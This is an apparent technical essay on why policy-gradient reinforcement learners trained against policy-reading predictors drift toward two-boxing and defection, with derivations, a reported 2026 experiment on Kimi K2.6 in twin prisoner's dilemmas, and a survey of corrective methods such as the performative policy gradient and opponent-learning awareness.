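No fixed action makes a profit, because an agent that always takes the same box loses $1 every time and one that always takes neither gets nothing. The best policy takes a box about 4.6 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of only about one cent. Under this policy, all four simulations take neither box about 83 per cent of the time, and when they do, the predictor puts $3 in a random box. Taking a box for $1 then returns $1.50 on average. If the agent took boxes more often, the simulations would differ more often and the boxes would usually be empty.

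When the best policy takes a box, it picks one box 79 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. The uneven split helps only when all four simulations take the same box and the real agent takes the other one. The policy takes boxes so rarely that the uneven split adds less than a millionth of a dollar to the average payoff. A learner that estimates J from sampled rewards would have almost no chance of finding the exact split, but missing it would barely reduce the average payoff.

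### When the predictor knows the seed

Randomising protects the man in Damascus only if Death can't foresee the result. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives him a fair coin that Death cannot predict. Evidential decision theory recommends tossing it, and without it he cannot escape. If he instead uses a pseudo-random generator and Death knows the seed, Death knows which city he will pick and waits there. J is then 0 for every p, so the gradient is zero everywhere and a learner cannot improve by changing p.

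When the predictor has the seed, each action has a fixed reward, as in an ordinary decision process, so some pure policy is optimal again. In the asymmetric version, Aleppo always gives a reward of 5 and Damascus always gives 0, so the man should always go to Aleppo. In the Newcomb problem, if the predictor runs the program three times with the agent's own seed, it gets the same action each time, so the majority is always correct. J is then 5 + 5p, and both the profitable mixture and the trap disappear. The threshold predictor changes in the same way if it uses the seed to forecast the action instead of looking at p.

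Access to the seed may also be partial. Suppose that in the asymmetric version Death knows the seed with probability s and otherwise draws a separate sample from the policy. Then

J(x) = s × 5x + (1 − s)(20x − 15x²)

The best x rises from 2/3 when s = 0 to 5/6 when s = 1/2, and reaches 1 when s = 2/3. So some mixing is worthwhile as long as Death knows the seed less than two thirds of the time.

Cooper and colleagues make a similar comparison for a version of the two-box offer in which the predictor runs only one simulation. If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to pick one of the two boxes at random. The agent pays $1 for the box and finds the $3 half the time, so its average profit is $0.50. If the agent and its simulation cannot randomise independently and always pick the same box, that box is always empty, and the best policy is to take neither.

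### What an entropy bonus does

Programmers often reward a policy for randomising, so that the learner doesn't stop trying some actions too early. They add an entropy bonus to the objective, which for two actions becomes

J(p) + τH(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy H is zero for a pure policy and highest, at about 0.69, for an even mixture. The bonus τH, where τ is its weight, adds τ ln((1 − p)/p) to the slope. The magnitude of this term grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

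The bonus rewards mixing whether or not mixing helps against the predictor. In the original Death in Damascus, J and H both peak at 1/2, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy, and an agent that mixes evenly may be responding to Death or only to the bonus. In the asymmetric version the difference is visible, because the bonus moves the best policy from 2/3 to about 0.65 when τ = 1 and about 0.57 when τ = 10. Bell and colleagues introduced that version for a similar reason, since a softmax agent at high temperature mixes almost evenly whatever the problem.

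In the Newcomb problem with one sample, mixing has no benefit, but the entropy bonus changes the best policy from p = 1 to p = σ(5/τ). With τ = 1, the agent one-boxes 99.3 per cent of the time and J falls only slightly. With τ = 5, it one-boxes only 73 per cent of the time, and J falls from 10 to about 8.7.

A large enough bonus can, however, free a learner from the trap created by the majority-of-three predictor. With τ = 1, the slope of the combined objective is positive from p = 0 to p ≈ 0.87, so exact gradient ascent reaches that point from any lower starting value. J is 10.18 there, compared with its maximum of 10.22, and the programmer can then reduce τ to zero to recover the difference. If τ is below about 0.985, the trap remains. Even at τ = 1, progress is slow near p = 0.02, where the slope is barely positive.

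The bonus does not help in this way with the threshold predictor or under Nozick's rule. With the threshold predictor, the bonus and the gradient of J both lower the probability of one-boxing when it is above the threshold of 1/2. Under Nozick's rule, the bonus pushes the policy away from pure one-boxing. In both cases, gradient ascent with τ = 1 from any mixed policy ends with the agent one-boxing less than 1 per cent of the time.

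## Why can ordinary policy-gradient training still end in two-boxing?

A learner can follow the exact gradient of J in the Newcomb problem only if it knows how the predictor responds to changes in θ. It normally has only a record of its actions and rewards, so policy-gradient algorithms estimate the gradient from that record. The usual estimate assumes that rewards and transitions do not depend on θ. A policy-reading predictor breaks this assumption, and the estimate then omits the predictor term. In the Newcomb problem, the remaining term has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign.

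### Deriving the score-function estimator

In a problem with one state, J is the sum of π_θ(a) q(a) over the actions, and the derivation starts by differentiating this sum. If q(a) does not depend on θ, only the action probabilities change, so

dJ/dθ = Σ_a q(a) dπ_θ(a)/dθ

This is the step that fails when a predictor reads the policy. The rest of the derivation is exact.

The learner does not know q(a), so it has to turn the sum into an average over actions that it draws. The derivative of log π_θ(a) is the derivative of π_θ(a) divided by π_θ(a), which means that

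dπ_θ(a)/dθ = π_θ(a) × d log π_θ(a)/dθ

Substituting this into the sum gives

dJ/dθ = Σ_a π_θ(a) × q(a) × d log π_θ(a)/dθ

Each term now contains the probability of drawing action a. The sum is therefore the expected value of

r × d log π_θ(a)/dθ

when the agent draws a from its policy and receives the reward r. This product is the *score-function estimator*, and the derivative of the log-probability is the *score*. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, draws an action, calculates the product and moves θ by η times the result.

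With many states, the learner records a whole trajectory of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P = log P(first state) + Σ log π_θ(a | s) + Σ log T(s′ | s, a)

If θ appears only in the policy terms, the other terms vanish when the learner differentiates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "magic" of the result, because an agent can improve its policy while treating the world as an unknown source of samples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly states that only the policy depends on θ and that everything else counts as a constant. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same assumption partway through its proof, where rewards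 and transitions for a given action do not depend on the policy.

In a Newcomblike decision process, the transition function T and the reward function R both depend on the policy, so they have derivatives with respect to θ. The standard proof of the policy gradient theorem omits these derivatives.

### What it returns in Newcomb's problem

With the softmax policy p = σ(θ), the score is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. The average rewards are 10p and 10p + 5, so the expected value of the estimator is

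p × 10p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) × (−p) = −5p(1 − p)

The true gradient is +5p(1 − p). The estimator has returned the action term alone, without the predictor term of +10p(1 − p).

Individual samples show how this happens. At p = 0.5, four outcomes are equally likely:

| Action | Opaque box | Reward | Score | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full | 10 | +0.5 | +5 |
| One-box | Empty | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
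| Two-box | Full | 15 | −0.5 | −7.5 |
| Two-box | Empty | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The average update is −1.25. The largest update comes when the agent two-boxes and finds the opaque box full. The box was full because the predictor sampled one-boxing from the agent's policy, but the update credits the whole reward of 15 to two-boxing.

An average step with η = 1 moves θ from 0 to −1.25 and p from 0.50 to about 0.22, which lowers the average reward from 7.5 to about 6.1. Exact gradient ascent from the same point would raise it to about 8.9. Further steps keep lowering p. With η = 0.1, an agent that follows the estimator's expected value goes from one-boxing 99 per cent of the time to 1 per cent in about 430 steps. Its average reward falls at every step, from 9.95 to 5.05.

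*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the expected value of the estimator is a covariance between the reward and the score, because the score averages zero. A part of the reward therefore affects this expected value only if its average differs between actions. The contents of the opaque box have no effect, because at p = 0.8 the box is full in 80 per cent of rounds whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. The average rewards differ only by the 5 in the transparent box, which the agent gets only by two-boxing.

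Each update uses samples from the current policy, and within those samples one-boxing is not correlated with full boxes. The two are correlated over a whole training run, since both are common early on and rare later.

Leaving out the predictor term is sometimes harmless. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus problem, the gradient's two terms are equal, so the estimator returns half the true gradient. The agent takes smaller steps but still learns to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time.

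### Why the usual refinements don't help

REINFORCE gives noisy estimates, and programmers rarely use it in its plain form. Its refinements reduce the noise or keep the steps small. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they all build on the same theorem, so they rely on its assumption.

The simplest refinement subtracts a *baseline*, such as the average reward, before multiplying by the score. This leaves the expected value unchanged, because the score averages zero and so does any constant times the score. At p = 0.8, one-boxing earns 8, two-boxing earns 13 and the average is 9. With the average as the baseline, one-boxing counts as −1 and two-boxing as +4. The expected update is

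0.8 × (−1) × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × (−0.8) = −0.8

which is again −5p(1 − p). As the agent one-boxes less, its average reward falls and the baseline falls with it, so two-boxing continues to look better than average.

An actor-critic method trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the value of states or actions, and uses its estimates in place of some of the sampled rewards. A perfect critic would supply q_π(a) without noise, so the learner would calculate the action term exactly, but that term would still point towards two-boxing. Collecting more samples also makes the estimate of the action term more accurate without changing its direction.

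Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training language models, reuses each batch of samples for several updates. It weights each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its probability when the agent sampled it. These weights correct for the change in the agent's actions but not for the change in the predictor's response, so PPO optimises the average reward as if the chance of a full box stayed where it was when the batch was collected. PPO also clips the ratios, which limits how far one batch can move the policy, but the next batch moves it further in the same direction.

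Group-relative methods sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. Every answer in the group comes from the same policy and faces a predictor that has read it, so the comparison measures only the difference between actions. The group would have to include answers from different policies to show how the predictor responds to the policy.

Training on a mix of problems does not get around this, although a reader suggested it might in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The reader's idea was that if an agent earns more in the problems where it cooperates, the difference might encourage cooperation, unless a baseline removes it. To see why this does not work, suppose that an agent faces two equally common versions of the Newcomb problem, each with its own prompt. It one-boxes with probability 0.9 after prompt A and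 0.1 after prompt B, and the predictor reads the policy for each prompt separately.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average over all such choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one-boxing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Reward for two-boxing | 14 | 6 | 6.8 |

Averaged over both prompts, one-boxing earns more, because the agent mostly one-boxes where the box is usually full. But the expected update is −0.45 for each prompt, with or without a baseline. The score measures how far an action departs from what the agent usually does after that prompt, so differences between prompts cancel out.

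### A policy driven to a return of −24

Two-boxing costs the agent half its reward in the Newcomb problem. The loss can be much worse in the example from Bell and colleagues where the best policy mixes almost evenly. Both actions there carry the same penalty, 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action. The first action always pays 1 more than the second, so the expected value of the estimator is p(1 − p), which is positive at every mixed policy. Training therefore drives p towards 1. The true gradient is p(1 − p) × (101 − 200p), which turns negative once p passes 0.505. The table leaves out the common factor p(1 − p):

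| p | J | True gradient | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.505 | 0.5025 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −19 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −15.10 | −79 | +1 |
| 1 | −24.00 | −99 | +1 |

An agent that starts with an even mixture first moves towards the best policy, which earns about 0.5, but then passes it and continues towards a return of −24. Only policies that take the first action less than 1 per cent of the time do worse. The estimator cannot detect the decline because the penalty is the same for both actions.

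### When the sampled reward carries the correlation

The estimator works correctly against a realised-action predictor. If the predictor always foresees the action the agent draws, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, whatever the value of p. These payoffs do not depend on θ, so the assumption in the derivation holds and the estimator returns the true gradient, +5p(1 − p).

The policy-reading and realised-action predictors give the same J, 5 + 5p, so an agent at p = 0.5 earns 7.5 on average against either, but the samples differ. Against the realised-action predictor, half the samples are one-boxing with a reward of 10, and each contributes +5 to the update. The other half are two-boxing with a reward of 5, and each contributes −2.5. The average update is +1.25, compared with −1.25 against the policy-reading predictor.

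With a less accurate predictor, the estimator still favours one-boxing as long as accuracy is above 0.75, which is also when one-boxing has the higher J.

There are intermediate cases too. Suppose that the predictor knows the agent's random seed in a fraction s of rounds and otherwise draws its own sample. J is still 5 + 5p for every s. The action values are now

One-boxing: 10s + 10(1 − s)p

Two-boxing: 10(1 − s)p + 5

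The difference is 10s − 5, so the agent learns to one-box if s is above one half and to two-box if s is below it. The predictor's access to the seed doesn't change how good any policy is, but it determines which policy the agent learns.

Programmers could create this correlation deliberately by giving two copies of an agent the same random seed, so that they always make the same choice. The comment on Redwood Research's blog notes that this would depart from typical training.

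### Does every reinforcement learner one-box if the problem repeats?

In a 2019 comment on Finnveden, Vanessa Kosoy argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The agent would come to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, though physically it does not. Kosoy thought philosophers went wrong by assuming a model of the problem without asking how an agent could learn it.

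The argument holds if the agent's record shows that one-boxing and full boxes go together. Whether it does depends on what the predictor uses. In the table, the middle column gives the extra return that the estimator credits to one-boxing, counting later rounds with the discount factor γ:

| How the predictor decides whether to fill the box | Credit for one-boxing | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
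| Foresees the action drawn this round | +5 | One-boxing |
| Draws its own sample from the current policy | −5 | Two-boxing |
| Copies the agent's action from the last round | −5 + 10γ | One-boxing if γ is above 0.5 |
| Samples from the policy used in the last round | −5 | Two-boxing |

Kosoy's claim is right for the first predictor. It is also right for the third if the agent values later rounds enough, because one-boxing now fills the next box. Kosoy explained later in the discussion that "converges" referred to agents whose discount factor approaches 1, which satisfies that condition. But a programmer may treat each round as a separate episode, with one prompt, one action and one reward. The discount factor is then effectively zero, and the agent two-boxes against the third predictor as well.

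Against the second and fourth predictors, repetition doesn't help at any discount factor. The agent never observes that one-boxing brings the money, because the box is full equally often after either action. This is most surprising in the fourth case, where J favours one-boxing whenever γ is above 0.5. The next round's box there depends on the policy but not on the particular action drawn, so the estimator gives that action no credit for a full box.

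Kosoy's claim, as first stated, is therefore too broad. It fails for policy-gradient learners and for the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues analysed, which can settle only on two-boxing against a policy-reading predictor. In a later reply to Demski, Kosoy distinguished between predictors that learn from past choices and those that only analyse source code. That version fits the table much better.

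Aryal and colleagues built an agent that one-boxes against a policy-reading predictor. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which an agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across a set of possible environments. But the agent had the predictor's response built in from the start, so its one-boxing doesn't show that an agent could learn that response from rewards.

### Kimi K2.6 in twin prisoner's dilemmas

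In a twin prisoner's dilemma, a copy of the agent takes the predictor's place. Two copies of a model each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Cooperating costs a copy 1 point and gives the other copy 2:

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

If the model cooperates with probability p, so does its copy, and the two draws are independent. Cooperating then earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p, so

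J(p) = p(2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

The model's expected reward rises with p, its probability of cooperating. But at any given p, cooperating yields 1 less than defecting, so the training signal for cooperation is −1. The estimator leaves out the predictor term, which is +2. Apart from a constant, this is a Newcomb problem with 2 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 test of the effect on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test used 32 prompts, each stating that the other player was a copy with the same weights and prompt. In one, two fishing captains each decide whether to limit their catch or trawl everything. In another, each copy names a colour, and warm colours count as cooperating. The prompts avoid words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but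 Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma.

On half of the prompts, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2. J is then 9p − 8p², which is highest at p ≈ 0.56, so the best policy sometimes defects. Always defecting still scores 0, less than any other policy. The training signal for cooperation is −1 − 8p, so it pushes towards defection more strongly than before.

At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded every answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, and then subtracted the group's mean grade. Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, with the lower payoff for defecting:

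| | Opponents | Grade | Grade minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator | 11 cooperators, 4 defectors | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Each defector | 12 cooperators, 3 defectors | 1.60 | +0.85 |

The mean grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, here 0.75. A more cooperative group has a higher mean, but no answer in it gets credit for that. The gap between the two grades is about 1.13 because no answer plays against itself, and the gap approaches 1 in larger groups. Raw grades would also favour defection on average, as the researchers explained to a reader, and would add noise. If all 16 answers make the same choice, every grade equals the mean and the group produces no update. A model that always cooperated would therefore never learn to defect through this training.

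The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps, until its behaviour converged. They published sample answers to a prompt about two market stalls, each of which can hold or slash its price. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi reasoned that an identical copy would reach the same conclusion, and it held the price. At step 70 it slashed the price, because that pays more whatever the other stall does.

Some readers of the post objected that a training method must be broken if it lowers the average reward. The researchers replied that standard algorithms improve a policy as if the other copies stayed fixed. Suppose a model starts out cooperating 90 per cent of the time, which earns it 0.9 against its own copy. If it learned always to defect, it would earn 1.8 against the original version but 0 against a copy of itself. Testing it only against the original would therefore show its score doubling.

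Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found similar behaviour in several other open models. They trained the models in self-play with a group-relative method on three social dilemmas, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions. In all three, average rewards converged to the level of greedy play. These games last several rounds, so if players had returned each other's cooperation, each action would have affected later rewards, and the estimator can pick up that effect. The missing predictor term therefore explains only part of the result in these games.

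### Does the training change what the model believes?

The estimator explains why Kimi learned to defect in the training games, but it does not determine what the model will say about decision theory elsewhere. The researcher Alex Mallen had made both points. Training draws each action at random from the policy, so one copy's choice gives the algorithm no evidence about the other's, and defection gets more reinforcement. But a model could learn to defect in training without adopting causal decision theory in general. Mallen expected causal decision theory to generalise in models that care only about reward in the current episode, though even those models might not endorse it in philosophical discussion.

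Kimi's stated views did change. When the researchers asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory. They also used 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a decision theory benchmark. On 24, Kimi's answer changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and on 2 it changed the other way. The net change of 22 answers was about 32 per cent of those that had originally been evidential.

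Most of the 24 questions resemble the training games. Seven involve a predictor, eight involve several parties, three are prisoner's dilemmas against copies and three are stag hunts, a type of coordination game. Only three are abstract, and both answers that moved the other way were to abstract questions. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of a shift on purely abstract questions, and the main evidence for one is the question about the correct theory.

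The new view also depended on the wording. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 attempts before or after training.

The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and a design chosen to make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general training with several agents may involve far more data, but the pressure towards causal reasoning may be weaker and noisier, and further training might easily override it. They have no good estimate of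 how large the effect would be in such training.

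## How can a gradient method take the predictor into account?

The score-function estimator returns only the action term because it treats the predictor's response as fixed. A learner can recover the predictor term only with extra information about that response, which may be the predictor's samples, the derivatives of the environment's response, or a model of how the other party learns.

### Scoring the predictor's samples

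Suppose that the predictor runs the agent's program once and gets the action b, while the agent itself draws the action a. The two draws are independent, so the pair has probability π_θ(a) π_θ(b), and

J = Σ_a Σ_b π_θ(a) π_θ(b) r(a, b)

The reward r(a, b) for a given pair of draws does not depend on θ. The usual derivation therefore works again, except that θ now appears in two log-probabilities instead of one. The gradient of J is the expected value of

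r × (d log π_θ(a)/dθ + d log π_θ(b)/dθ)

In other words, the learner adds the score of the predictor's sample to the score of its own action. At p = 0.5 in the Newcomb problem, four outcomes are equally likely:

| Agent's action | Predictor's sample | Reward | Sum of scores | Reward × sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | +1 | +10 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 15 | 0 | 0 |
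| Two-box | Two-box | 5 | −1 | −5 |

The average update is +1.25, which is the true gradient. With the ordinary estimator, the largest update came from two-boxing with a full box, which pushed the agent towards two-boxing by 7.5. Here the predictor's sample pushes the agent towards one-boxing by the same amount, so that outcome produces no net update.

For any p, the expected update is

p² × 10 × 2(1 − p) + p(1 − p) × 15 × (1 − 2p) + (1 − p)² × 5 × (−2p) = +5p(1 − p)

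A baseline still leaves the expected value unchanged, and it now greatly reduces the noise. If the learner subtracts the average reward of 7.5 at p = 0.5, the four products become 2.5, 0, 0 and 2.5, and their variance falls from about 30 to about 1.6.

This method requires the predictor's samples, but not the rule that the predictor uses to turn them into a decision about the box. With a one-sample predictor, the learner can work out the sample from the contents of the box. With the majority-of-three predictor, the contents show only the majority, so the learner needs a record of all three samples. It then gets the exact gradient, p(1 − p)(60p(1 − p) − 5), by adding the samples' scores to its own. The trap near p = 0 remains, because it is a feature of J itself.

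The correct update also depends on where the predictor's samples came from. If the predictor sampled an old checkpoint, the samples do not depend on the current θ and the learner should not score them. If the predictor used the agent's own random seed, its sample and the agent's action are a single draw, which the learner should score only once because scoring it twice would double the update.

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the same correction means crediting each copy with the other copy's points too. In the simpler games that Kimi played, cooperating raises the two copies' total by 1, so a training signal based on that total would be +1 for cooperation, which matches the slope of J = p. In the games where a lone defector gets 10 points, the signal would be 9 − 16p, which matches the slope of J = 9p − 8p².

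### The performative policy gradient

A predictor that reads the action probabilities directly leaves no samples to score. Basu and colleagues instead differentiate the environment's response. The ordinary derivation drops the derivatives of the transition function T and the reward function R, and their performative policy gradient theorem puts both back. For each step of a trajectory, the estimate adds

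(return − baseline) × (d log π_θ(a | s)/dθ + d log T(s′ | s, a, π_θ)/dθ) + dR/dθ

discounted by γ for each step that has passed.

We can apply this to the Newcomb problem in two ways. The first is to average over the contents of the box, which makes the rewards 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. Both have the derivative 10p(1 − p) with respect to θ, so the reward term adds exactly the missing predictor term. The second is to treat "box full" as a state that the environment enters with probability p. The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, the same as the score of a sampled one-box, so this gives the same update as scoring the predictor's sample.

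The theorem as printed multiplies the transition term by the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. This cannot be quite right. The advantage does not depend on the next state, and the derivative of log T averages to zero over next states, so the transition term would add nothing on average. The algorithm avoids the problem by using the return from the sampled trajectory, which does depend on the next state.

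The learner needs the derivatives of T and R with respect to θ, and it cannot work these out from rewards collected under a single policy. In the Newcomb problem, it would have to know that the chance of a full box equals p. The algorithm takes some of this knowledge as an input. For their most detailed results, Basu and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in the policy's parameters and that transition probabilities have a particular exponential form. This is an odd model of a predictor, because the environment responds to the parameters as well as to the behaviour they produce. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state changes these rewards, even though it leaves a softmax policy unchanged.

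The convergence guarantee covers softmax policies in environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that

- rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax
- rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in policy
- their derivatives with respect to the policy change gradually in the same sense.

The one-sample predictor satisfies these conditions, but the threshold predictor and Nozick's rule do not. The guarantee also depends on a coverage number, Cov, which measures how many times more often the best policy might take some action in some state than the current policy does. In the Newcomb problem, Cov is 1/p for a policy that one-boxes with probability p, so it has no upper limit unless something keeps p away from zero.

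Under these assumptions, the best policy found during training comes within ε of the optimum, plus a remaining error of order Cov/(1 − γ)². The number of steps needed grows in proportion to

|S| |A|² Cov² / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the exponential model, the remaining error falls to order 1/(1 − γ).

That error is large, because no policy can have a return above Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 10 if Rmax is 1 and γ is 0.9. The bound behind the exponential result allows a policy with zero gradient to fall short of the optimum by this amount, so a policy that earns nothing could satisfy it. The claim that the algorithm converges to performatively optimal policies is therefore much stronger than the guarantee. The general bound does shrink when the environment responds less to the policy. Basu and colleagues suggest that some error may be inherent to the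 field.

They tested the algorithm on an 8 × 8 grid where one agent proposes moves for an actor that must reach a goal and avoid hazards. A second agent can override each move, and it adapts immediately to the first agent's policy. They compared the algorithm with two methods that seek performatively stable policies: the repeated retraining of Mandal and colleagues, and a later method that also reuses data from earlier deployments. Across 20 random seeds, the new algorithm's average return rose from about 0 to about 18 over 1,000 iterations, or to about 11 with an entropy bonus. Repeated retraining stayed near 0, and the later method improved little. The new algorithm's behaviour was still changing at the end, whereas repeated retraining had settled almost completely.

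The size of this advantage is hard to interpret. The listed costs total at most 0.55 per step, so with γ = 0.9 their discounted sum cannot exceed 5.5 in magnitude. The figure of 18 must include something else. The comparison also lacks an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which would have shown how much the added terms contribute.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* avoids these derivatives by estimating the gradient from the returns of slightly altered policies. It proves that this method converges to the performatively optimal policy in polynomial time if the objective includes a strong enough regulariser. The paper appeared two months before the first version of Basu and colleagues' paper.

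### Differentiating through the other party's learning

The other party may also be a learner that adapts to the agent over time. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method for this case, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner with parameters θ₁ tries to increase its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the other agent's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η dV₂/dθ₂

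Here Δθ₂ is the gradient step the other agent is about to take to increase its own return, V₂. This step depends on θ₁ because the other agent learns from playing against the first. LOLA differentiates through that dependence, so the first agent can choose its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other learns. *LOQA* (2024), which describes a later method of this kind, uses the term "opponent shaping" for steering another agent through its learning.

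To see how this would work in the Newcomb problem, suppose that the predictor fills the box with probability m and adjusts m to make its forecasts more accurate. Its accuracy is pm + (1 − p)(1 − m), which has a slope of 2p − 1 in m. A learning step of size η therefore changes m to m + η(2p − 1), and the agent's return after that step is

10(m + η(2p − 1)) + 5(1 − p)

The slope in p is 20η − 5. An agent that ignores the predictor's learning uses only the −5 term, so it moves towards two-boxing. A LOLA agent uses the whole slope, so it moves towards one-boxing if the predictor learns fast enough (η above 0.25).

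But once m reaches 1, more one-boxing cannot raise it, so the LOLA agent starts to two-box more often. This shift stops at p = 1/2, because below that point the predictor would begin to empty the box. The agent then earns 12.5, the most any policy can earn against the threshold predictor.

This calculation uses the predictor's objective, its current m and its learning rate, but real learners may have only some of this information. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that the original LOLA work included a version that learns from sampled play and builds a model of the other agent when its parameters are hidden. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, usually cooperating after the other player cooperated and defecting after it defected.

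LOLA can fail when its model of the other agent is wrong. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes a naive opponent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and does no shaping of its own. If both agents use LOLA, each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learners would keep. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces part of this problem to a term that the original method dropped from the derivative. The term reflects how θ₁ affects what the agent gains or loses from a change in θ₂. It is zero in the Newcomb example, where a unit of m is always worth 10, but restoring it helped make learning stable in other games.

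A more recent method requires less information. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study two agents that share one key in a grid world. Each gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the agent that uses the key first must drop it for the other, which cannot observe the drop. All nine algorithms they tested got the shared reward less often than agents acting at random.

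Actor-critic agents began to succeed once they could see their own previous action, but their results varied widely. Malenfant and Richards then derived a correction to the policy gradient that made success more consistent. The learner does not need access to the other agent's policy, but it must be able to separate its individual reward from the shared one. Because the task is fully cooperative, they did not test the correction against a predictor with different aims.

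### Agents that can see how similar they are

Two agents can act as each other's predictors if each has some information about the other's policy. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues let each agent see a single noisy number that measures how different the two policies are. The agents then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

In a simple version, cooperating gives the other agent 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each agent has a threshold. It sees the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each gets 3.

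Suppose one agent lowers its threshold from 1 by a small amount δ. The difference between the policies rises by δ, so the other agent defects with probability δ, which lowers the first agent's expected payoff by 3δ. Because the first agent's threshold has fallen and the number it sees has risen, it now defects with probability 2δ, which raises its expected payoff by 2δ. The net change is −δ, so the first agent does better to keep its threshold at 1. The gain corresponds to the action term and the loss to the predictor term, and an agent that knows how the difference number works can calculate both.

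It is also an equilibrium for both agents to always defect, so learners may not find the cooperative one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learners find it in a more complex game, where each policy was a neural network with about 9,000 parameters. The network produced a list of numbers that could be closer to a "cooperate" pattern or a "defect" pattern. Full mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and full mutual defection gave −5.

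Each network first learned separately to score well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The researchers called this pretraining "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random", after its intended result. The two networks then trained against each other by alternating best response, in which each takes a turn to improve its payoff while the other stays fixed. The researchers could calculate expected payoffs exactly, including how a policy change affects the difference number and therefore the opponent's behaviour.

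| | Runs | Average payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 28 | −2.77 | Partial cooperation in 26 runs |
| Without pretraining | 26 | −5.26 | Mostly mutual defection |

The cooperative outcomes seem to be local equilibria. In all but one of the successful runs, none of 10,000 random changes to each network's parameters improved its payoff. The players' final payoffs were almost equal, differing by 0.04 on average. But the networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining and quickly lost part of that cooperation when they trained against each other.

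Without pretraining, the gradient contained no useful predictor term at the start. A random opponent does not cooperate more with similar agents, so defecting is the best response to it, and neither agent has an incentive to develop the policy that would make cooperation worthwhile. Pretraining against copies avoids this problem, but it may work less well outside the experiment, because an agent that can tell a copy from a random network may not recognise a trained opponent that defects.

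The researchers also tried LOLA without pretraining, with 128 combinations of settings. It sometimes reached similar cooperative policies, but changing only the random seed could turn a success into a failure. With one of the better combinations, 12 of 20 further runs ended in partial cooperation, and in 7 of those 12 the cooperation had not been steady over the last 5,000 steps.

### A causal decision theorist inside the simulation

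Scoring the predictor's samples treats each one as though the agent had chosen it. A similar idea in philosophy would lead causal decision theorists to one-box. As in Neal's analysis of the majority-of-three predictor, the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. As Cooper and colleagues present the argument, an agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half should reason that one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is real. The expected gain is

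0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

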